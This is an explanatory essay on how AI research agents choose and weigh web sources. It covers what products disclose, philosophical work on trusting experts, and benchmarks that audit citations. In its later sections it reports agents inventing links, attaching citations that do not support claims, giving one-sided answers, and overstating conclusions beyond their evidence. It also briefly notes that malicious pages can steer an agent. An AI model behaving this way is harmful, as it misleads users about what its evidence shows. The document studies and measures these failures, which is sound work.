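# Letting users audit how an AI research agent selected and weighed its sources

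## What does a research agent do with its sources, and what is a user shown?

An AI research agent is a system that takes a question, runs its own web searches, reads some of what it finds and writes a report with links to sources. Google launched its version, Deep Research, in December 2024, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral offer similar products. One request can lead an agent to read up to hundreds of websites, according to Google's *Gemini Deep Research*. The user receives the report and its links, but mostly doesn't see the pages the agent found and didn't use, or its reasons for trusting one source over another. How much of this the user should see is an open design question.

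A research agent is built around a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. The model writes an answer piece by piece, predicting each piece from the text before it. Its training ends on some date, and it keeps no record of which text each fact came from, so an answer from training alone may be out of date and gives the reader no sources to check. A common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software fetches portions of documents that might be relevant to the user's question and gives them to the model with the question (Willison, 2025). The model may still answer from its training data or make something up.

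In its simple form, this fetching happens once. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, an engineering account from the time of Claude Opus 4, contrasts such "static retrieval" with an agent that searches in many steps and changes course as it reads. The extra steps make the agent better at hard questions, but they also add points at which a source can be lost.

### From question to report

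Suppose a user asks whether a heat pump would lower the heating bill of an old house in a cold region. The agent first makes a plan, which might split the question into energy prices, performance at low temperatures and installation cost. Some systems clarify the request before planning. OpenAI's *Deep research*, a developers' guide to its o3 and o4-mini research models, describes how ChatGPT uses an intermediate model to ask the user clarifying questions and then rewrite the request as a longer prompt. The plan limits the evidence before any search begins, because the agent will probably write no query about insulation if the plan doesn't mention it.

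The agent then sends queries to a search engine. Google's developer documentation, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, estimates about 80 queries for a typical task and up to 160 for the more thorough version of the agent. For each query, the search engine returns a ranked list of pages, usually with a title, an address and a snippet, which is a few lines of text suggesting what the page contains. Every page on the list counts as retrieved, but most of the web never appears on one. A Finnish field trial of heat pumps might fit the question perfectly and still be missing because the agent searched in English or the engine ranked the trial too low. In that case the agent did not reject the trial, because it had no sign that the trial existed.

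The agent then opens some of the retrieved pages, fetching their full text. Google's *Gemini Deep Research Agent* lists separate tools for searching the public web and for reading and summarizing a page's content. The agent has little evidence for choosing which pages to open, so it may retrieve a relevant university study but not open it because the snippet happens to quote a paragraph about plumbing.

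Sometimes the model does not even see the snippet. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the documentation for the search function it sells to developers, describes "dynamic filtering", in which the model writes and runs code that filters the search results before any of them reach its context window (the text it can take in at one time). This code can discard a page before the model has read any of it. An agent can also cite a page it never opened, because the search results themselves contain text.

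What the agent reads changes what it looks for. A page on winter electricity tariffs may prompt new queries about tariffs, while a different top result would have sent the search elsewhere. In Anthropic's system, a lead agent divides the question among several subagents, which each search, evaluate the results and return condensed findings. The lead agent works from those findings, which may contain no trace of a page that a subagent opened and dismissed. *InterDeepResearch* (Pan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates the material that accumulates during a run into search results, raw pages and "processed information", such as summaries that the agent has written from the other two. By the end of a run, the agent may be relying largely on its own notes.

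Google says its agent stops searching when the model determines that it has enough information, but there are also hard limits. Google's agent can run for at most 60 minutes. Developers using Anthropic's tool can cap the number of searches, and OpenAI's standard setting caps how much text from search results the tool can return in one run. Because of these limits, an agent can miss a source that one more query would have found.

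The agent now weighs its sources and writes the report, leaving out some of the pages it opened. It may omit a regulator's price table because the table repeated figures from elsewhere, because it distrusted the table, because the table contradicted the emerging answer, or because it lost track of the table over a long run. A user can't tell these cases apart, since in each one the table was opened but not cited. Other sources are cited but outweighed. For example, the report may cite a trial in which bills went up and still conclude that bills go down. The user can see that the trial was outweighed, but often not why.

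Links can be added after the report is written. In the system Anthropic describes, once the research loop ends, a separate component called the CitationAgent goes through the documents and the report to find where citations belong. A link added this way can be correct, because the page supports the sentence, but still not be faithful, because the agent didn't rely on the page when it wrote the sentence.

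### Where reliability judgments enter

A reliability judgment is an estimate, stated or implicit, of how far a source can be believed on a given matter. A developer may make some of these judgments before the agent's first search. According to OpenAI's documentation, developers using its web search tool can restrict results to up to 100 domains or block up to 100. The sample code, for a question about the diabetes drug semaglutide, allows PubMed, the World Health Organization and three other medical sites, and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. Whoever chose those sites judged their reliability, and the person who reads the answer may never learn of it.

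The agent also relies on another judgment, the search engine's ranking of results. Google advertises that Deep Research uses its search algorithm "to find quality sources from credible sites". But a high rank is an uncertain sign of quality. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early versions of its agent consistently chose content farms, sites that mass-produce pages to rank well in search results, over authoritative but lower-ranked sources such as academic PDFs and personal blogs. Anthropic added rules of thumb about source quality to the agent's prompts, which helped. Those rules are a third judgment that affects which sources the agent opens and relies on.

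The agent makes more judgments once it has retrieved text. Anthropic's subagents assess the quality of each batch of results before writing the next query. Google says that Gemini "critically evaluates the information" and identifies inconsistencies as it builds the report. If a manufacturer claims large savings and a consumer group measured small ones, the agent must decide which figure goes into the summary and which into a subordinate clause. That decision may show only in the wording, such as "studies show" for one source and "some critics argue" for another.

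### What an agent could disclose

A company could disclose three things about this process to its users. The first is selection, or which pages the agent retrieved, which of those it opened and which it cited. The second is discarded evidence, the material the agent retrieved or read but did not use, including what that material says about the question. The third is reliability judgments, the agent's estimates of how far to believe each source and its reasons for them. A company can easily disclose one of these without the others. For example, a list of sixty web addresses discloses selection, but users would have to open each one to find out whether any of them contradicts the report.

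Information about how an agent selected and weighed its sources can come from citations, from the log or from the agent's self-report. Every product provides citations, but they cover only the last stage of selection. They necessarily leave out evidence the agent discarded, and they show little about a source's reliability beyond the fact that the agent thought it fit to link.

The log is the record of searches and page visits kept by the software around the model. Because the model does not write it, the log does not depend on the model giving an accurate account of its own steps. A good log can distinguish the pages the agent opened from those it only retrieved, and if it stores their text, it also preserves the evidence the agent discarded. When users complained that Anthropic's agent was missing obvious information, the company's engineers could not tell whether it had written bad queries,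 chosen poor sources or run into broken tools until they added full tracing of its runs. A log does not record the agent's reasons. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue that a record of queries, retrieved papers and executed code also lacks the links from each claim to its evidence, which they want agents to store as provenance. A log also cannot list the sources the agent never retrieved, though an expert might guess from the queries what they missed.

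Users have to look for reasons in the self-report, the agent's written account of what it did and why. For example, the agent might write, "I gave the manufacturer's figures less weight because they come from a laboratory test." The model generates this account, just as it generates the report itself, so the account's accuracy needs separate evidence. Products often mix the log and self-report in a single panel, and "trace" means whatever mixture the user sees.

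### What the products show at the end of 2026

According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the user can edit the research plan before the run, follow progress, and interrupt to change the focus or the sources the agent may consult. The finished report comes with citations, a "sources used" section and an activity history. OpenAI does not specify there whether "sources used" means every page the agent opened or only those it cited. The difference matters a great deal for an audit, because a list of only the cited pages would repeat the links in the text.

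Google's Gemini also presents a plan for approval, and Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* explains how to choose in advance which sources the agent may use. During the run, a thinking panel shows the model's own running account of what it has learned and what it intends to do next. McHugh-Johnson (2025), in *6 tips to get the most out of Gemini Deep Research*, described a second view called "Sites browsed", which lists websites without further detail on the process. She recommended it as a way to discover interesting sites while waiting. When the user exports the report, the citations go into a works-cited section.

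Anthropic and Mistral document less. Anthropic's *Use research on Claude* promises "easy-to-check citations" but does not mention a list of pages that Claude read and left out. Mistral's *Do I get access to Deep Research sources?* says that buttons in the report open the full reference for a source. It says the links appear "whenever possible" but does not explain what that means. None of the four companies' help pages cited here describes a view that lists rejected sources with the reasons for rejecting them. Pan and colleagues call the process displays of most commercial systems simplified and incomplete.

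Outside developers could build a better display, but only from what the companies' APIs (application programming interfaces, the channels through which other software calls a model) return. OpenAI's API reports selection in detail, listing each search, each opened page and each search within a page as a separate action. By default it adds only the citations. Developers must request the complete list of addresses that the model consulted, which OpenAI notes is often longer than the list of citations. OpenAI requires developers to display the citations as prominent, clickable links but sets no such rule for the longer list. The guide to its research models does suggest that developers might show users the whole sequence of actions, but the purpose is to let them check what private data the agent has sent out, not how it used its sources.

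Anthropic's interface returns the address, title and age of each search result, but encrypts the text. The developer's software must pass the encrypted block back unchanged so the model can read it again later in the conversation. A citation includes at most 150 characters of the source, roughly one sentence, which is sometimes enough to confirm a figure. Anyone who wants to inspect the evidence the agent discarded must therefore fetch the pages again, and they may have changed by then. When code has filtered the results, the developer can also omit the result blocks from the response.

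The interfaces show less of the model's reasoning than of anything else. Anthropic never returns Claude's raw reasoning, only a summary, and many models omit even the summary by default. Google's research agent sends summaries of its thinking only if the developer turns them on, and without them the developer may receive only the final result. Google warns developers that the agent may process malicious web pages, and recommends that they review the citations to verify the sources. That review would miss a malicious page that influenced the agent's searches but wasn't cited.

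## Why check the sources if the agent has already judged them?

People believe most of what they hear without checking it. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to the station doesn't ask to see a map. The user of a research agent could treat its report the same way, since the agent has probably read more pages on her question than she will. Philosophers disagree about when a person is entitled to rely on testimony, their term for what people learn from the word of others.

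Tyler Burge gives one of the most permissive answers. In his view, a person has a default right to accept a claim that someone presents as true, provided that she understands it and has no stronger reason to doubt it. She needs no evidence that the speaker is reliable. John Hardwig thinks a layperson can gain knowledge from an expert but calls her reliance "blind", because she lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, discusses both views. He leaves open whether Burge's default right exists, but argues that facts about the speaker can strengthen or destroy it. Suppose you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You may well be justified in believing the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. A user makes a similar but less extreme discovery when she learns from the log that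 her agent cited a page it never opened, because the agent may have seen a snippet.

### The novice and the two experts

Burge's default doesn't help when two speakers contradict each other, since nobody can be entitled to believe both. Goldman therefore asks how a novice can choose between rival experts in a field where she doesn't trust her own opinion. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and past track records.

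When a manufacturer and a consumer group disagree about heat pumps, a research agent must choose between them, and the user then faces the same problem in deciding whether to trust the agent's choice. A report with links gives her only some of Goldman's five kinds of evidence.

The report usually contains arguments, but the agent has paraphrased them and already decided which side is right. Goldman thinks novices can seldom judge expert arguments directly, because they can't tell whether many of the premises are true. But a novice can sometimes notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and infer that the first knows more. The user can't make that inference if the agent discarded the objections. Goldman also warns that a quick, smooth delivery is a poor sign of knowledge. That applies even more to a language model, which can write smoothly even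 when its evidence is weak.

Agreement between sources is easier to see, because a report may link six pages to one claim. Goldman uses probability theory to show when the extra pages should count. The weight of a source's report is the probability that the source would make the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that it would make the claim if it were false. Suppose a website would report a true claim about heat pumps 80% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. Its report has a weight of 4, which raises a user's confidence from 50% to 80%. A second, equally reliable site that did its own measurements multiplies the weight by another 4, and her confidence rises to 94%. But if the second site copies the first whether the claim is true or false, it multiplies the weight by 1, and she should stay at 80%. Six links to pages that all repeat one manufacturer's press release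 should therefore count as one, and a list of links doesn't show whether the pages are independent or copied.

A link also shows the publisher, which is a rough credential, but seldom shows who paid for the work. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of company-sponsored ones. If only one of two sources has such a financial interest, the novice can favour the other. Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, considers the harder case in which every available expert may be biased, or the novice can't tell which of them are. A user might well face this case if all the pages on a heat pump model came from people who sell heat pumps or gas.

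Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. An ordinary person can't now check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse in 2130, but anyone in the right place on the day can see whether it was correct. Our user could likewise compare a report's forecast with next winter's bill. But a cited report comes with no track record for the agent or its sources, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time she has built one up. Goldman also says novices will only occasionally know the track records of the experts they are judging. He ends cautiously hopeful, while *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up the problem.

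### Deferring to the agent or weighing its word

If the user has good grounds to think the agent judges sources better than she does, perhaps she should stop second-guessing it. Linda Zagzebski defends such deference in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012), adapting Joseph Raz's account of political authority. On her account, an authority's word is a preemptive reason, meaning that it replaces a person's own reasons on the matter instead of being added to them. A driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it doesn't weigh the law against being in a hurry. The deference is justified if the person conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working the matter out herself. Zagzebski thinks that governing one's own mind well requires deferring in such cases. The authority doesn't have to be a person. According to a review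 of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, it can also be an object or a strategy, which seems to leave room for a research agent.

Raz's main argument is about error rates. Suppose the agent is wrong on 10% of questions in some field and the user on 30%. She gives its answers extra weight but still makes the final decision. When the extra weight leads her to accept the agent's answer, she errs only as often as the agent does. When she still overrules it, she errs as often as before. She would make the fewest errors if she never overruled it. Zagzebski adds evidence from experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one 25%. People tend to guess green on 75% of trials and are right 62.5% of the time, while rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time.

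Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, rejects both the argument and the view. She points out that people could match the rats without discarding any reasons if they treated the authority's word as strong enough to outweigh their own reasons every time. Someone who follows the authority except when she knows it is wrong will do better than someone who always follows it, but she can spot the exceptions only by using the background knowledge that Zagzebski wants her to set aside. A patient prescribed 4,000 pills an hour recognizes the absurdity because of everything else she knows. Lackey also doubts that Zagzebski can explain what to do when two authorities disagree, since choosing the better-supported one means weighing evidence. And a person who has deferred for years and then loses faith in the authority has no evidence of her own to rely on.

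Lackey thinks we should treat experts as advisors, whose testimony is one piece of evidence among others. Jurors already do this when they hear experts from both sides. An advisor must also be able to answer questions. Lackey imagines an oncologist, Matilda, who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying only on a colleague's one-line diagnosis. The diagnosis is right and Matilda knows it, but she can't explain the test results or respond to a challenge, so Lackey thinks she shouldn't flatly assert it. The lead agent in Anthropic's system can be in the same position, because it works from its subagents' condensed findings and may not have the pages they came from.

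In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends a more limited form of deference. He argues that an expert has normally already considered the layperson's evidence, so a layperson who adds it to the expert's verdict counts it twice. If she then departs from the verdict, she is probably making a mistake. He also argues that a judgment can seem outrageous and still be right. A beginner in logic may be certain that an argument is invalid when his instructor correctly says it is valid. But Grundmann's argument holds only if the layperson has no reason to think that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert's judgment rests on matters outside the expert's field, or that the same evidence allows more than one rational answer.

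The first condition often fails when a user asks about her own life. The owner of the old house knows that the north wall is damp, the radiators are small, and she heats only two rooms. The agent has more information about heat pumps, but it can't find these facts on the web. On Grundmann's view, the agent's verdict doesn't preempt evidence that the agent never considered, so she may still use what she knows about her house. He makes a similar exception for what a person knows by introspection. For example, a patient in terrible pain may reject a doctor's claim that she feels none. The user could include the facts about her house in her request, but she would still need to know whether they affected the searches or the conclusion.

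So both sides of the dispute give the user a reason to check the report's sources. Before she defers to the agent, she must know what it took into account. If she treats the report as advice instead, she must know how strong its evidence is and whether it overlaps with her own. Suppose an installer's brochure had already persuaded her, and the agent relied on the same brochure. Without a list of sources, she would count it twice. She has the strongest case for deferring completely when she has no evidence of her own and the agent has a good record on the question, such as the boiling point of a refrigerant.

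### Can disclosure distort the work?

Even if users have reasons to look, the disclosure may not help them. The philosopher Onora O'Neill says people must be able to access disclosed information, understand it and test it. A list of sixty addresses is accessible but hard to test, and a search result that the developer receives in encrypted form isn't accessible. O'Neill also warned, in her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, that people may "massage the truth" when they know that all their words will become public.

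In *Transparency is Surveillance*, Nguyen builds a broader objection on that warning. Experts often act on reasons that outsiders can't evaluate, such as a paediatrician's trained sense that a baby is ill. If experts must justify themselves to the public, some will invent acceptable reasons (deception), some will do only what they can publicly defend (limitation), and some will adopt the public's measure as their own goal (guidance). One of Nguyen's examples is Charity Navigator, which for years rated charities largely on how little they spent on overheads. The measure looked sensible to donors, but it pushed charities to cut staff until they worked less well.

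Nguyen writes about people. Even if an agent doesn't mind being watched, its developers decide how to train and prompt it, and they have an incentive to improve whatever users can see. If users rewarded reports for citing many government sites, a developer might train an agent to prefer those sites over a specialist's blog with better measurements. An agent required to give a one-line reason for each source might also produce respectable-sounding reasons that had nothing to do with its choice. Nguyen's argument therefore applies most strongly to reliability judgments. A log of opened pages contains no justifications, so it leaves less room for deception, though a developer could still pad it with pages the agent didn't need.

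Nguyen still thinks transparency exposes bias and corruption and is often worth its drawbacks. He also describes ways to reduce those drawbacks. Observers can judge results instead of reasoning where a field has what he calls a litmus test, a success that outsiders can recognize, such as a bridge that stays up. Other experts can inspect the work, since they are less likely to misunderstand it. A layperson can also extend trust along a chain, from engineers whose bridges stand to the materials scientists they rely on, and from them to physicists. These methods still require trust. Nguyen is pessimistic about laypeople's ability to pick the right experts, and he thinks they are no better at picking the right litmus test.

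His objection is weakest when the expert's task depends on values the expert has no special knowledge of. A doctor knows more than a patient about treatments, but not about what the patient wants from her life. Nguyen applies the same reasoning to COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Its developers had to choose between conceptions of fairness, and skill in machine learning didn't make them experts on that. A research agent makes smaller choices of this kind when it decides whether cost, comfort or emissions should matter most in a recommendation.

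### How well people judge sources

The case for showing users the sources also assumes that users can judge them. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University tested this in *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019). They watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites while thinking aloud. One task compared articles on bullying from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body, and the American College of Pediatricians, a much smaller group that broke away over adoption by same-sex couples. All the fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable, but only half of the historians and a fifth of the students did.

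The historians and students tended to stay on the page and study its design, references and "About" section, all of which the publisher controls. The fact-checkers soon opened new tabs to find out what others said about the organization, which Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. The sample was small, but the result suggests that intelligence and general research training are not enough to judge a source well. It also suggests that citations are of limited help, because a user who follows a link and reads the page carefully may learn less about its reliability than one who spends two minutes checking elsewhere. Experiments on AI search have also measured whether users open the links at all.

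People can learn the technique. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2022) compared high-school students in one district who took six 50-minute lessons from their teachers with students in matched classes. Across 499 students, those who took the lessons improved significantly more at judging online sources. A pop-up recommending fact-checkers' techniques had narrower effects. In two online experiments with 5,387 participants, Panizza and colleagues (2022) found that people who saw the pop-up used the techniques more, but were more accurate only when they didn't know the source.

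Searching elsewhere can also backfire. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett et al., 2024) found that people who searched the web to check false news articles became more likely to believe them. The effect was concentrated among those whose searches returned low-quality results. An agent could do the lateral reading itself and tell the user who runs each site and what others say about it. That would save time, but the user would then depend on the agent for the evidence needed to check the agent's work.

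### What an audit is for

People may want to audit an agent for different purposes, and they need different records for each. The most obvious purpose is to catch errors. For that, a user needs the passage behind each claim and the strongest evidence the agent left out, but not its whole search history.

She may also want to apply her own standards. An agent might summarize every source correctly and still rely on industry-funded trials that she would exclude, or on studies of houses in a milder climate than hers. Neither choice is a mistake, but to choose differently she needs to see the agent's criteria and the sources it left out.

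A single report is almost useless for holding an agent's maker to account. Nguyen separates transparency, which makes information available, from accountability, which adds a formal process of evaluation and sanctions. If an agent favoured the websites of its maker's business partners, one user would see only a few plausible links, but a regulator or researcher with the logs of thousands of runs could detect the pattern. This kind of audit requires less work from ordinary users and fits Nguyen's preference for expert inspectors, but the public must trust those inspectors, some of whom may hope to work for the companies they inspect.

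## Do the cited sources support what the report says?

The most basic way to audit a report is to follow its links and compare each cited sentence with the linked page. This tests citation correctness, which means whether the source supports the claim it is cited for. A correctly cited claim can still be false and mislead the reader. For example, an agent might repeat an exaggerated savings figure from a heat pump manufacturer's brochure and link to the brochure.

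*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, uses a judge model to assess separately whether the original citation supports the claim and whether the available evidence as a whole does. Few tests go beyond the citation. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, found no benchmark that checks the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to the reliability of the source.

### Scoring a report by hand

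*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual scoring method as part of a benchmark called ALCE. Software splits the report into claims, fetches the text of each cited page, and uses a language model to judge whether that text supports the claim. It then computes citation recall, which is the share of claims fully supported by their own citations, and citation precision, which is the share of citations that help support a claim.

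Suppose the heat pump report makes five claims and lists four sources. In the table below, "cited" means the report links the claim to that source, and "supports" means the source's text backs the claim.

| Claim | Brochure | Field trial | Price table | Owner survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A heat pump gives three units of heat per unit of electricity | cited, supports | supports | – | – |
| 2. It gives less in severe cold | – | cited, supports | – | cited, supports |
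| 3. Electricity costs three times as much as gas | cited | – | supports | – |
| 4. Most owners' bills fall | cited | – | – | – |
| 5. Installation takes about three days | – | – | – | supports |

Only claims 1 and 2 have citations that support them, so recall is 2 out of 5, or 40%. Claim 3 fails because it links to the brochure instead of the price table, which has the figure. Claim 5 fails because it has no link. Three of the report's five citations support their claims, so precision is 60%. An agent could raise its recall by attaching every source to every claim, but its precision would fall sharply. It could also get perfect precision by writing one well-sourced sentence and leaving forty others without links.

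Two pages may each support half of a claim, so the method tests all of a claim's citations together. It counts a citation as irrelevant if the cited page doesn't support the claim alone and the other citations support the claim without it. Researchers differ over how to score partial support. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) gives a citation credit for precision even if it supports only part of a claim, while *CompareDR* has a separate "partial" label. Two teams can therefore give the same report different scores even if they agree on what every page contains.

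### DeepTRACE's eight measures

Checking each link ignores most of the cells in the heat pump table, such as the price table's support for claim 3. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025) presents an audit that uses every cell. Its software fills in two matrices, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. The citation matrix records which sources each statement links to. The factual support matrix records which of the listed sources support the statement, whether or not it links to them. The heat pump table combines the two matrices.

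Five of the eight measures come from these matrices. Citation accuracy is the number of cells marked in both matrices divided by the number of citations, which is 3/5 for the heat pump report. Citation thoroughness is the same overlap divided by the number of cells marked in the support matrix, or 3/6. The share of unsupported statements is 1/5, because only claim 4 has no support in any listed source. The share of uncited sources is 1/4, because no claim cites the price table. Source necessity is the share of sources needed to support every claim that has any support. It is 3/4, because the price table, the survey and either the brochure or the trial would be enough.

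The other three measures concern the text. One is the share of statements that help answer the question. The remaining two apply only to debate questions. An answer counts as one-sided unless it includes at least one statement on each side, and as overconfident if it is one-sided and a judge model gives its tone the top confidence score.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to public AI search products and research agents in August 2025. Of these, 168 were debate questions and 135 came from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine. The table shows the results for the research agents, in per cent except for the number of sources.

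| Research agent | Sources listed | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | One-sided | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 18 | 12.5 | 79.1 | 87.5 | 54.7 | 15.2 |
| You.com Deep Research | 57 | 74.6 | 72.3 | 83.5 | 63.1 | 19.6 |
| You.com ARI | 199 | 62.9 | 39.3 | 96.8 | 0.0 | – |
| Gemini Deep Research | 33 | 53.6 | 50.3 | 27.1 | 80.1 | 11.2 |
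| Copilot Think Deeper | 4 | 90.2 | 62.1 | 13.2 | 94.8 | 0.0 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 8 | 97.5 | 58.0 | 9.1 | 63.1 | 5.6 |

GPT-5 had by far the smallest share of unsupported statements and the highest citation accuracy, but about one in five of its citations still didn't support the statement they were attached to. You.com's ARI listed about 200 sources per answer and cited nearly every page that supported a statement, but it also added so many other links that six in ten of its citations were wrong. A user who checked a few citations would often land on a page that didn't support the sentence, even when another page on the list did.

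Some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. Perplexity's reports contained about six citations on average, of which three or four were accurate, yet fewer than one relevant statement per report had support from any listed source. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the results table but 40.3% in the text. GPT-5's lead on unsupported statements is too large for these inconsistencies to explain, but the order of the weaker systems is less certain.

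On debate questions, the research agents usually gave one-sided answers in cautious language. Perplexity's research mode was overconfident on only 5.6% of these questions, compared with 81.6% for its ordinary search, but it gave one-sided answers to 63.1%. Microsoft's Copilot was one-sided about half the time in ordinary search and nearly always in its research mode.

This is partly due to how the questions were worded. One asked, "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", which invites reasons for one side. When the researchers asked GPT-5 why bottled water should be banned, and then why it should not be, it argued for the side each question assumed. That is useful to someone preparing for a debate, but it is a problem for someone who doesn't realize that her question assumes an answer, because she could check every link in the report and find nothing wrong. The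 test is also lenient, since an answer counts as balanced if it includes a single opposing sentence.

### Working links and missing facts

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions that a single score can blur: whether the link works, whether the page is about the right subject, and whether the page supports the specific facts in the sentence. The researchers, who work at the accounting firm PwC, gave 14 language models web search and had them write cited reports on questions from a set of 130.

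For all 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right subject. The share of citations that passed the factual check ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.4 had almost no broken links, and 94% of its citations were on topic, but only 48% passed the factual check. A user who only checks that a linked page is on topic therefore learns little about whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

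The judge failed a citation if the page contradicted the claim, if the page didn't mention it, or if the judge was uncertain, so these numbers don't mean that half of GPT-5.4's facts were false. The software also applied a link at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences that had no link of their own, so a writer who cited a source only for the last sentence would fail on the others.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls (searches and similar actions) two of the models could make. When the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that passed the factual check fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and stayed on topic, so a user who checked only those things would miss the decline. The researchers suggest that the models mix up facts when they combine too many sources. Alternatively, longer research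 may produce longer passages with a single link at the end, which score worse under this method. Either way, a high number of searches or sources is a poor reason to trust a report.

Some links lead nowhere because the page never existed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) looks up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. It classes a link as invented if the archive has no copy, since a copy would show that the page once existed and later disappeared. The archive is incomplete, so some links classed as invented may have been real.

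Among ten models of the 2025 generation tested on one set of research questions, the share of invented links ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search to 13.3% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research. OpenAI's research agent had 10.1% dead links, but most of those pages had once existed, and only 3.5% of its links were invented. Together, the two research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models that ran a simple search. But Google's agent supplied almost three-quarters of the two agents' links, so the comparison mostly reflects one product.

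Invented links are also fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a tool for checking links, the share of dead links fell below 1% for all three, including a drop from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1. But the model has to act on the results. The much smaller GPT-5 nano used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged. A developer can run such a check before the user sees the report. A live page that lacks the claimed fact is harder to catch because the check has to include reading the page.

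### Conclusions that go beyond the evidence

A report can pass every check so far and still overstate its case. For example, it might conclude that heat pumps lower bills in cold regions, citing a trial that found savings only in well-insulated houses. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this smoothing in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. A smoothed claim draws on several pieces of evidence and is supported by some of them, but it is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole warrants.

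*ConflictScore* (2026) labels whether each document supports, contradicts or is irrelevant to each claim, then counts the claims that some documents support and others contradict. This would reveal a second trial in which bills rose. It could miss the insulation problem, because every document might support the claim under conditions that the report left out.

Singha Roy and colleagues designed their measure, SmoothScore, to catch such omissions. It has five steps:

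1. A language model extracts the report's main conclusions, usually between four and eight, keeping the original wording and every hedge.
2. Two agents read each document that the report cites. A support agent collects passages that back the conclusion, and a sceptic agent collects passages that contradict, limit or qualify it.
3. The model identifies the aspects of the conclusion that the documents discuss, such as insulation or electricity prices, and merges those that overlap.
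4. It files each passage under an aspect, whichever agent found it, so that evidence for and against the same point sits together.
5. A judge model reads the sorted evidence and gives the conclusion a score from 1 to 5.

The score depends on the smallest change that would make the conclusion faithful to the evidence. A score of 1 means the conclusion needs no change, and 2 means it needs a caveat. At 3, the writer would have to change its scope or certainty. At 4, the writer would have to make it much narrower or say that the evidence is mixed, and at 5 the writer would have to replace it. "Heat pumps lower bills in cold regions" would probably score 3 if the savings appeared only in insulated houses.

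The judge's instructions forbid it to decide by counting passages. This is sensible, because a sceptic agent that reads twenty documents will nearly always find some evidence against a conclusion. In one example from the paper, the two agents collected 61 passages in favour of a conclusion and 77 against. What evidence can refute a conclusion also depends on its wording. A trial in which heat pumps didn't lower bills would refute "heat pumps always lower bills" but not "heat pumps can lower bills".

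Singha Roy and colleagues scored reports from seven systems on 125 questions from four datasets, most of them about computer science and AI research. Each range in the table runs from a system's lowest result on any dataset to its highest.

| System | Mean score | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with search | 1.82–1.93 | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with search | 1.66–1.95 | 23–32% | 2–4% |
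| Claude Opus 5.5 with search | 2.20–2.42 | 45–54% | 3–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with search | 2.30–2.55 | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| DR Tulu (open model) | 2.49–2.70 | 59–68% | 7–13% |
| QUEST (open model) | 2.50–2.88 | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.05–3.27 | 85–93% | 22–35% |

Even the best systems overstated about a quarter of their main conclusions so much that the conclusions needed rewording. Outright fabrication was rare, and most systems gave few or no conclusions that scored 5. Typically, a faulty conclusion is broadly right but stated too generally or with too much certainty. This is hard for users to notice because any source they open will seem to agree with the report.

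The researchers describe three recurring patterns. The agent may combine findings that nobody has tested together. In one report, it claimed that three ways of speeding up a model would work in combination, although the sources had studied them only separately. It may also extend a result beyond the original experiment's conditions, or present a question as settled when it isn't. One report stated that a technique for training models across several institutions "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences in their data, but the sources showed that the technique reduced the problem without removing it. These patterns were especially common when a question asked the agent to choose between two approaches, perhaps because a clear choice leaves less room for qualifications.

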